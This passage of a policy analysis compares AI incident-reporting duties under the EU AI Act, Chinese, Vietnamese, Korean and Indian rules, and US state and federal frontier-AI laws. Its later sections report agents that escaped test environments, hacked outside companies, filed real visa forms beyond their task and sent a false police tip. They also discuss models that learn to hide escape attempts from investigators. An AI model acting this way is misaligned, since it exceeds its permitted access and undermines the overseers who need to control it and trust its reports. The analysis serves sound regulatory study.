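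### How the Commission reads "indirectly" and "serious"

The European Commission's draft uses much the same but-for test as the editors of the AI Incident Database to decide whether a malfunction caused the harm. In one example, software misreads a medical scan, and a doctor relies on the result and makes a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient. The software's error still counts as a cause, even though the doctor was involved in the decision. In another, a credit-scoring system wrongly flags someone as unreliable and a lender refuses them a loan.

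The refused loan passes the causation test but may still not be a serious incident. The Act does not require an infringement of fundamental rights to be "serious", but the Commission reads it narrowly, so providers would report only infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. A system that turns down people from certain neighbourhoods would qualify, but a single wrongly refused applicant would not. This keeps authorities from being overwhelmed by individual complaints. However, the draft gives no figure for "large scale", and a provider may not have the data to notice the problem. In the earlier example of a hiring tool that shortlisted 12% of men and 10% of women, the employer has those figures, but the provider may never see them.

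The threshold for serious harm to health is fairly low. Such harm includes a life-threatening illness, a temporary impairment of a bodily function, a longer hospital stay, and a psychological illness that stops someone from managing daily life. Two extra nights in hospital because of an AI error would meet the threshold.

Under the draft, harm to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property as intended. The amount of damage is not decisive but should exceed 5% of the purchase price, a threshold that can exclude large losses and include small ones. Damage of €90,000 to a building that cost €2 million is too little, at 4.5%, while a ruined €400 phone qualifies. The draft also lists cultural value and effects on people's livelihoods as factors, so an authority could probably avoid the oddest results.

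The bar for infrastructure is much higher because the disruption must also be irreversible. The European Commission's examples include contaminated water, records that nobody can restore and a power substation that would take years to replace. A two-day blackout affecting a million people would normally not qualify if the power then came back, unless it also led to one of the other harms, such as a death.

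The draft excludes harm caused by users' wrong, unexpected use of the system or by their unexpected errors. This limit is reasonable when the provider could not have foreseen the mistake, but it also gives providers an incentive to blame users. For example, a dispatcher who accepts a wrong ranking after a thousand correct ones has made an error, but it is one the provider should expect.

### Who reports, and when

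The provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. If the provider doesn't know the location, under the draft it reports to the authority of the country where the deployer has its place of business.

| What happened | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement | 2 days after the provider becomes aware |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
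| A person's death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, the shared interests of people in several countries. The European Commission considers that such a breach triggers the two-day limit only if it is also a serious incident.

These periods are outer limits. The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. If the ambulance service's provider hears of a death on 1 March and suspects its software on 3 March, it should report on 3 March rather than wait until 11 March. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

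The deadline is less clear if the provider suspects nothing until 20 March. The draft does not define awareness, and a serious incident is by definition one that an AI system led to, so the provider could argue that it was not aware of one until then. Accepting this argument too readily would let a slow investigation postpone the deadline, so a careful provider would count from the first credible news of the harm.

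Deployers have to report an incident to the provider immediately, and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties, so an ambulance service, for example, would have to investigate software it did not build.

After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Under the draft, such alterations include software updates and changes to log files. The Act requires only notice, not permission, so the provider can save a copy of the system and its logs, tell the authority and fix a dangerous fault the same day.

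The authority must take appropriate measures, such as ordering a recall, within seven days of the report. If the provider and the authority both used the full time allowed, 22 days could pass between the provider learning of a serious injury and the authority acting. The authority also informs the Commission and, if the incident concerns fundamental rights, the national bodies that protect them. A provider that fails to report can face the same maximum fine as for most other breaches of the Act, according to the figures in Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025).

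Providers of systems supervised by the AI Office follow a different procedure. Under the Omnibus, available on EUR-Lex, they report to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a system from a company based in Ireland harms someone in Portugal, the AI Office informs the Irish authority. The provision does not mention informing the authority in the country where the harm occurred.

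Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the reports. Another ambulance service using the same software would learn of the fault only if the provider or an authority chose to warn it. The draft's section on the Commission's role is a one-line placeholder that mentions an alert system.

### Whether the duty applies yet

Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement*, an entry in a tracker of new laws, lists the reporting duty as in force since 2 August 2026. This seems formally right, because the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and the reporting duty is in Article 73, which is in a later chapter.

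But the better reading is that no provider has to report under Article 73 until December 2027 for listed uses, or August 2028 for regulated products. Article 73 binds providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among the postponed ones. The amended Article 111(2) on EUR-Lex supports this reading, because it exempts every high-risk system already on the market unless its design later changes significantly. The deployer's duty to notify the provider is clearly delayed, because it is in one of the postponed sections.

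The exemption could last beyond those dates. For example, a company that launches a hiring tool for private employers in 2026 and never significantly changes it may never have to report an incident under Article 73.

The guidance was due by 2 August 2025. The Commission published the draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November. By late July 2026 it had not issued a final version, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The thresholds described above could therefore change.

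### One event, several reports

Other EU laws already require reports of some of the same events. In these cases, the AI Act sometimes defers to the other law and sometimes requires an additional report.

Article 73 of the AI Act mostly does not apply to medical devices. If a hospital system that rates how urgently patients need a doctor is a medical device, its manufacturer reports a patient's death under medical device law, which has the same time limits of 2, 10 and 15 days. Article 73 then covers only infringements of fundamental rights, for example if the system consistently underrated the urgency of patients from one ethnic group. Deaths from faulty diagnostic software, perhaps the most obvious AI incidents, will therefore rarely appear among the deaths reported under the AI Act.

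The European Commission's draft seems inconsistent on critical infrastructure. Article 73(9) of the AI Act limits reports to fundamental rights if the provider of a system with a listed use has an equivalent reporting duty. Citing NIS2, the EU's network security law, the Commission concludes that AI used in roads, water, gas and electricity needs reports only about rights. One of its examples is a system that cuts power to poor areas first because it uses a proxy for household income. But an earlier part of the draft treats an irreversible disruption already reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the AI Act too.

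The two laws may also bind different companies. NIS2 generally applies to the operator of a power grid, while Article 73(9) refers to the AI system's provider, which may be a software firm outside NIS2. If the exemption covers the whole sector, the two-day limit for infrastructure applies to almost nothing. If it covers only providers that have an equivalent duty themselves, which fits the Act's wording better, the software firm still has to report.

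Harm from AI in lifts and toys may have to be reported under both the AI Act and the law on the product. Article 73 does not cover cars or aircraft. The draft still lists machinery as covered, but since the Omnibus, the reporting requirements for machinery are to come from machinery law instead.

Suppose that in 2028 attackers exploit a flaw in a bank's credit-scoring software. They copy applicants' data and tamper with the system, which then refuses credit to hundreds of people because of where they live.

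| Law | Who reports | To whom | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | The software's manufacturer | National cybersecurity teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours, then 72 hours |
| DORA, on digital security in finance | The bank | Its financial supervisor | Normally within 24 hours |
| GDPR, on data protection | The bank | The data protection authority | 72 hours |
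| AI Act | The system's provider | The market surveillance authority | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread |

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to use a single online platform to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), the platform forwards each report to the relevant national teams and to ENISA.

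These reports serve different purposes. The cybersecurity teams need to know about the flaw so that other users can protect themselves, while the market surveillance authority needs to know who was refused credit. But the bank and the manufacturer have to describe one attack four times, mostly within three days, when they understand it least. The European Commission promised to explain how the AI Act fits with the other laws.

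### Harm that no single system causes

In January 2026, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz criticised the draft in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* for assuming that each incident is a single event caused by one system. They cite pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which reacted to one another and pushed prices up without any agreement to do so. They also cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems triggered one another and shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes.

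The but-for test can handle some of these cases. If prices would have risen only with both system A and system B in use, both are causes. The test fails when each system would have been enough by itself. Suppose two screening tools wrongly reject an applicant. If one tool had not been used, the other would still have rejected her, so neither counts as a cause and neither provider has to report. The final guidance could fix this by basing a provider's duty to report on whether its system contributed to the harm.

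New guidance would not help with AI systems that set petrol prices or trade shares, because neither use is listed as high-risk. Even where the systems are high-risk, each provider sees only its own system, so an authority might have to combine market data to notice a pattern across several systems.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues also object that the draft guidance has no route for reports from users, researchers or whistleblowers. The Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected infringement, but this only partly answers the objection, because a system can hurt someone even if its provider has broken no rule. The Commission had not published the final guidance by late July 2026, so it had not answered any of these objections there.

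### China, South Korea, Vietnam and India

China's cybersecurity law covers some AI failures. The Cyberspace Administration of China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They cover events that damage networks, information systems or data, including those caused by software defects as well as attacks. They sort incidents into four grades, using criteria that include the two below.

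| Grade | People whose personal data leaked | Direct economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | At least 100 million | At least ¥100 million |
| Major | At least 10 million | At least ¥20 million |
| Relatively major | At least 1 million | At least ¥5 million |
| General | Fewer | Less |

Operators must report incidents in the top three grades. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report, central government bodies have two hours, and most other companies have four. Operators must then submit a fuller report within 30 days of dealing with the incident. Those that took reasonable precautions and reported properly may receive a lighter penalty or none, which gives them a limited safe harbour.

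Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, is closer to the EU's. It covers serious incidents in the operation of AI systems, including events that only risk causing significant harm, so some near misses qualify. Developers and providers must urgently fix, suspend or withdraw the system and notify the authorities, while deployers and users must record the incident and report it promptly. The law itself sets no deadline in hours or days and leaves the details to the government.

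South Korea's AI Basic Act has no general duty to report individual incidents. Developers of models above a compute threshold must set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results of their safety measures to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can also investigate after a complaint. Other Korean laws require companies to report data leaks and cyberattacks.

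In November 2025, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology recommended a national AI incident database in its governance guidelines, but India has not yet proposed a duty to report to it. The guidelines emphasize learning from reports instead of punishing those who file them. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, already requires reports of cyber incidents within six hours, and its list of reportable incidents has included attacks on AI systems since 2022.

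These differences determine which failures an authority learns about. If an ordinary chatbot leaked two million users' conversations, a Chinese operator would normally have four hours to report the leak. A European operator would have 72 hours under data protection law and no duty to report under Article 73, because the chatbot is not high-risk. If a caller died after an AI system gave their emergency call too low a priority, the case would fall under Vietnam's law and eventually under Article 73, but probably not under China's cybersecurity rules or Korea's AI Basic Act.

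| | Trigger | Reporter | Recipient | Deadline | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | One of four harms from a high-risk system | Provider, or deployer if the provider is unreachable | Market surveillance authority or AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days | Not required |
| China, cybersecurity rules | Cybersecurity incident in the top three grades | Network operator | Cyberspace authorities, sector regulators or police, depending on the operator | 1 to 4 hours | Not required |
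| Vietnam, AI law | Serious harm, or a risk of it, from an AI system | Developers, providers, deployers and users | Competent authority, through a national AI portal | Promptly; no fixed period in the law | Not required by the incident provisions |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | No trigger for individual incidents | Developers above the compute threshold submit results of safety measures | Ministry of Science and ICT | None for incidents | Not required |
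| India, proposed database | AI incidents, still to be defined in detail | Voluntary | National database | None | Undecided |

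## Duties on frontier developers, tested on the incidents of 2026

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, so it does not apply to a general-purpose model that a company is still testing in-house. Other rules require the companies that train the most capable models to report certain events. An incident in July 2026 tested these rules. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

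Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). No US law clearly required OpenAI to report the attack to a government, and lawyers disagree about whether EU law did.

### One definition in three states

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds:

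- Theft or tampering: someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights (the parameters that training adjusts) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Catastrophic harm: a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control: loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

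A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

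The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline also applies only to critical safety incidents. If a developer learns that thieves have copied its model's weights and plan to use them in an attack next week, neither deadline applies despite the imminent danger, because the theft is not a critical safety incident until it hurts someone.

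A report needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office must send legislators and the governor an annual summary without company names. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the Office, normally every three months. The state could learn about a dangerous unreleased model from these summaries, but they cover a company's own assessments rather than individual incidents.

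New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Both use essentially the same definition but allow only 72 hours for a report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The final version of the RAISE Act, which New York's governor signed in March 2026, lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

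New York's deadline is shorter than California's but may start later. According to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. A company that notices strange behaviour on 1 March and concludes on 20 March that it was a critical safety incident would have until 23 March to report it. In California, a regulator could argue that the company discovered the incident on 1 March and had to report it by 16 March.

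### The breach under the state definition

Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) compared the breach with this definition. The table follows their analysis of the deception category and applies the other three categories to the known facts.

| What the law requires | The Hugging Face breach | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or tampering that causes death or injury | Nobody was hurt | No |
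| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An autonomous cyberattack, but far below 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | The agents went beyond OpenAI's limits but hurt nobody | No |
| Deceptive techniques against the developer… | The agents bypassed restrictions, perhaps without hiding it | Unclear |
| …to subvert its controls or monitoring | They left the test environment | Probably |
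| …outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour | The test was for hacking in a closed environment, not for attacks on real companies | Probably |
| …showing materially increased catastrophic risk | Limited financial harm and no injuries | Doubtful |

Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet. Autonomous hacking makes a disaster more likely, but so do most improvements in model capabilities, and this breach was far from causing mass injury.

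There is also a reasonable argument that the developer had a duty to report. The law requires increased risk, which can exist without harm, and the agents' conduct matched two of the three kinds it lists: an unsupervised cyberattack and evading the developer's control. But the risk must increase "materially". Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts had put the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack by an AI agent at 2 in 1,000 before the breach and 3 in 1,000 after it. The risk would have grown by half but would still be small, and the law sets no figure for deciding whether that increase is material. The developer is the first to judge whether it must report.

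California officials said the breach fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). But Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the threshold.

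The deeper problem is that, under SB 53, the developer has to determine whether a model deceived it, or whether the risk has materially grown, before any report is due. An authority needs logs, instructions and test conditions to answer those questions itself, and a report is supposed to help it get them.

This also undermines the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. If the breach was not reportable, the state's first annual summary could omit the most widely discussed AI incident of 2026. The yearly review of SB 53's definitions does not have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

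### Whether EU law required a report

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents and report relevant information about them, including possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay. "Serious incident" has the same meaning as in Article 73, so it covers only the four harms described earlier.

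The European Commission's guidelines for providers of these models add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding. Measure 9.3 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 code that OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for a first report. The deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement.

| Serious incident | Deadline under Measure 9.3 |
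|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The five-day category fits the Hugging Face breach well, but it is also the only one that is missing from the Act's definition.

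| Element of the EU duty | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model with systemic risk | Very likely, since these were among OpenAI's most capable models |
| The Act applies to a model in testing | Disputed |
| Death or serious harm to health | None known |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | None known |
| Infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | Possible if personal data leaked |
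| Serious harm to property or the environment | Doubtful, given the limited financial harm |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, under the non-binding guidelines | Yes |

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act required OpenAI to report the breach but may not require reports of future incidents. The Commission's guidelines support treating a break-in as a serious incident. Fischer and Presta, however, consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report, because the breach arguably caused none of the four harms.

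Lawyers and legislators also disagree about whether the Act covers the test. It exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. According to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, the Commission thinks that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that regulators will decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this does not provide enough legal certainty. He thinks lawmakers would have to update the Act if the exemption covers models that escape from a test. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, argues that the exemption cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that starts operating in the real world.

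Uuk's reading makes better sense of the exception for real-world testing, because a test that reaches another company's live systems has real-world effects, whatever the developer intended. The exemption also may not cover both of the models the agents ran on. Arnold and Llerena describe only one as unreleased, and if the other was already on the EU market, OpenAI could hardly claim that it was still in development.

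The argument about harm is more evenly balanced. The binding definition lists four harms. The Commission's guidelines add a fifth, but they do not change the definition, so a court could well have sided with OpenAI if the company had not notified the AI Office. OpenAI did notify the office, so no court has had to decide.

The Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. The investigation also covers Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organisations too (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, which MLex describes as its first regulatory move under the Act. These requests may produce more information than the reporting duty did, because the Commission can send them even when there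 is no agreement that a serious incident has occurred.

### What US agencies call a control incident

In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. The guidance's definition of a control incident does not require harm and fits the breach more easily than the state or EU definitions do.

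| Element of a control incident | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| One or more AI agents take significant actions | They broke into another company's systems |
| Neither the operator nor an attacker directed the actions | OpenAI set hacking tasks but did not direct an attack on Hugging Face |
| The actions compromise limits on the task or measures for human oversight | They left the test environment |
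| Effect on an outside party | Not required, though there was one |

The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or information is the target. For example, an agent could cause a control incident by making an unauthorised payment, without hacking anything.

A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. If an engineer had found an open connection in OpenAI's test environment and closed it before any agent used it, that could have been a near miss, even though no agent had broken a rule. The agencies value such cases because they can reveal weak controls. The AI Incident Database would usually leave them out, since nothing close to harm has happened.

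The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in an email that an agent reads. The distinction is useful to engineers, who would fix a hijacked agent differently from one that broke its limits by itself. But telling the two apart may take days of reading logs, so a report made in the first hours would have to list the cause as undetermined.

Only three of the ten practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Others cover preserving evidence and strengthening containment before restarting the agents. The guidance is not legally binding, and companies set their own criteria for severity because the agencies leave a shared scale for future work.

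### How long it took to tell anyone

The breach of Hugging Face was one of many. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The dates below come from *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Arnold, Llerena, Fischer, Presta and Hoefer, 2026). The open-source case comes from *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance think tank.

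| Incident | Developer | Delay before notification |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI | Hugging Face found the attack itself; OpenAI went public five days after Hugging Face did |
| Breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI | A month from discovery until OpenAI emailed a general government inbox |
| Hacks of three companies during an outside lab's test of Gemini | Google | Nearly two months until the public knew, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked |
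| 20 incomplete applications on the real US visa website, filed in May and August | Anthropic | Public disclosure in October; date of the report to the government unknown |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, sent in July | Anthropic | About two months until Anthropic noticed, then up to a few weeks until it told the police |
| Attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project | – | Unknown |

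The visa case shows why a definition limited to hacking or physical harm would miss some failures. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy did not load, the model found the real form online and submitted it. The State Department processed none of the applications, and its systems remained secure. No state law would require this incident to be reported, but it closely matches the federal definition of a control incident.

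A deadline of 72 hours after discovery could have shortened the Medicare delay from a month to three days. OpenAI apologised to Australia and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting for its internal investigation to end. In Philadelphia, most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so the same deadline would have made little difference. A faster warning there would have required better monitoring of the model's actions, or a way for the police to trace a suspicious message to the developer.

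The state laws and Article 55 require developers to report to governments, so even an on-time report to California's government might not have reached the Australian officials whose portal had been breached. The federal guidance recommends coordinating with affected parties, and the victim often needs the information most urgently.

### Proposals to widen the duty

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The following month GovAI recommended seven changes to US state and EU reporting rules:

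- require reports of near misses
- include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- make it easier to identify which agent took an action and who is responsible for it
- specify which data developers must preserve
- test safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports
- make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do, and share the lessons with the industry

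The first two would have brought the Hugging Face breach clearly within the rules. The investigation requirement would have made an investigation mandatory. OpenAI published a technical report and allowed METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to investigate, but it could have refused. GovAI found that the voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited.

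Arnold and Llerena would make theft of a model and loss of control reportable even if nobody is hurt. They would also cover unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or failures of a company's safeguards. They prefer to let regulators adjust the list, because people will learn less from some events once they understand them. They would keep the existing narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures.

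They also want regulators to be able to investigate. California would not have learned from SB 53's short form how difficult it was to leave the test environment, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice or whether it had seen similar behaviour before. Without those answers, an official could not tell whether the breach came from unusually capable models, which would call for stricter rules on the models, or from a badly secured test, which might only call for better engineering.

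Governor Gavin Newsom responded in September with Executive Order N-9-26, which revived parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would expand incident reporting, require independent testing and let the state order a dangerous model shut down immediately in an emergency. California legislators would still have to change the definition in SB 53, because an executive order cannot amend a law.

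In early December, Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1. It would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one and require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents, Lost Coast Outpost reports. In the Hugging Face case, the lower threshold would have made "materially increased catastrophic risk" easier to show, but someone would still have had to prove that the agents deceived OpenAI. The duty to disclose loss of control would not require proof of deception.

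The White House's new Super Intelligence Force announced in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process, according to Hoefer. The announcement is worded as an order, but Fischer and Presta find no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report such escapes. Until Congress passes one, it is unclear what the government could do to a company that did not report.

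A bill in Congress would create such a duty. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require frontier developers to report incidents within 72 hours, including loss of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if they caused no harm. The breach would very likely have qualified, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control". The bill would also replace the reporting rules of California, New York and Illinois. That would strengthen the duty for events like this one but stop states from going further.

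The FRONTIER Act also has a gap, since it gives the agency that receives the reports no power to demand documents. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Objections to wider reporting

Fear of lawsuits can discourage frank reports here too. Hoefer, who supports incident reporting, warns that such a report could also help a prosecutor. Criminal charges seem a smaller risk than lawsuits, because the main US law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, and here the agents acted without direction. When reporting is voluntary, developers that report honestly take on legal risks that silent ones avoid. A mandatory rule would reduce that disadvantage, provided the authority can find out who failed to report.

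Reporting duties may also lead companies to look less carefully. If a duty applies only to problems that a risk assessment uncovers, a company can reduce its reports by doing fewer assessments. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set minimum requirements for the assessments and let companies combine some findings in anonymous reports. Pressure to report fewer escapes might also lead a developer to train a model against the attempts it detects. The model might then learn to hide its attempts instead of stopping them, so the number of reports could fall while the danger grew. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this.

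Short deadlines also have a drawback, because the engineers who could write the report are the ones trying to stop the agents. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a full account once the event is over. They would allow more time for cases like Hugging Face than for emergencies that need the police. The extra time seems sensible if the developer has already warned the victim. Otherwise, even a short delay can leave another organisation exposed.

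The danger of legislating on thin evidence, which Carnegie's report also raises, is a stronger objection to shutdown powers or limits on training than to a reporting form that takes an afternoon to complete. If a reporting rule collects too many trivial events, a regulator can use the reports to identify those events and narrow the rule.

### Models that anyone can download

All of these duties depend on a large developer being able to see what its models do. OpenAI could investigate the Hugging Face breach because the agents ran under its control. When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can run a copy on their own computers, and the developer has no logs to check.

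Matias and Zhang argue that open models and the agents built on them therefore need a different approach. They consider a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers more worrying than the Hugging Face breach. The researchers showed that publicly available models on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to the next, and that this worm could adapt its strategy as it spread. A model small enough to run locally may be trained with far fewer than the 10²⁶ operations that trigger the state laws.

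Some reporting rules do apply to open models. SB 53 does not exempt frontier models whose weights are public, and the EU duty also covers open models with systemic risk. But SB 53's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, which may never happen if someone else is running the model. For models below the compute threshold, California only encourages developers to report.

Suppose a small accounting firm downloads such a model and uses it in an agent that pays invoices. The agent breaks into a supplier's system to find a missing bank account number. The model's developer does not know about the break-in, and the accounting firm is not a frontier developer because it has not trained a model. The supplier may report a cyberattack without realising that an AI agent was responsible. Data protection or cybersecurity law might still require a report, but the frontier laws would not.

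Matias and Zhang propose reporting along the whole supply chain, from the model's developer to the organisation that deploys the agent. They would assess risk by how independently a system acts, where it operates and which tools it can use, rather than by training compute alone. In the example, the main duty to report would fall on the accounting firm, which has the logs and gave the agent access to payments. Many small firms would need a simple form and clear standards, and the authority would receive far more reports than it would from a few frontier developers.

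Supply-chain reporting works less well against deliberate misuse. A criminal who releases a worm will not file a report, and the developer may never learn which model the worm used. The authority would have to rely on victims, who can report an attack but often cannot identify the agent behind it. GovAI's proposal for more reliable attribution could help where agents carry identification, but someone running a downloaded model could remove that identification.

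## Comparing incidents across databases and countries

Once several countries collect incident reports, people will compare their totals, and the safer country may well come out looking worse. The number of reported incidents depends on three things:

reported incidents = exposure × harms per use × share of harms that someone detects and reports

Exposure is the amount of use, such as miles driven or decisions made. Here are two countries with invented numbers.

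| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in a year | 10 million | 10 million |
| Harms per million uses | 20 | 40 |
| Harms | 200 | 400 |
| Share reported | 50% | 10% |
| **Reports** | **100** | **40** |

AI systems in Country B are twice as dangerous as those in Country A, but B has fewer than half as many reports. Dividing by exposure still makes A look more dangerous, with 10 reports per million uses compared with 4 in B. If B then passed a strict law that raised the share of incidents reported from 10% to 50%, its total would rise from 40 to 200 without any system becoming more dangerous.

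The share of harms that gets reported is hard to measure. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A country where users can easily complain may therefore record many incidents that another country misses. Auditing a random sample of uses would be slow, since at 40 harms per million uses, auditors would have to examine more than a million uses to find 50 harms. It would take less work to start from a separate list of harms, such as hospital records, and check how many appear among the incident reports.

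### A check against California's crash reports

Self-driving cars are one of the few kinds of AI with a good official record of incidents. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, whose entries come mostly from the news.

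From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded at most four such incidents in a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly figures was only 0.12, on a scale where 1 means they rise and fall together and 0 means no linear relationship. Allowing for delays of up to six months raised it to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

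The comparison is a little unfair to the database because the two records do not cover the same events. The database includes some incidents outside California and some involving Teslas with a human supervising. With so few incidents a month, chance also matters a lot. Even so, anyone who had used the database to follow crashes in California would have missed most of the changes.

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat, while incidents per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues attribute the number of incidents to more driving rather than worse driving. This is plausible, but a trend at least as strong as the one they found would appear by chance about 27% of the time.

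### One fault, three possible totals

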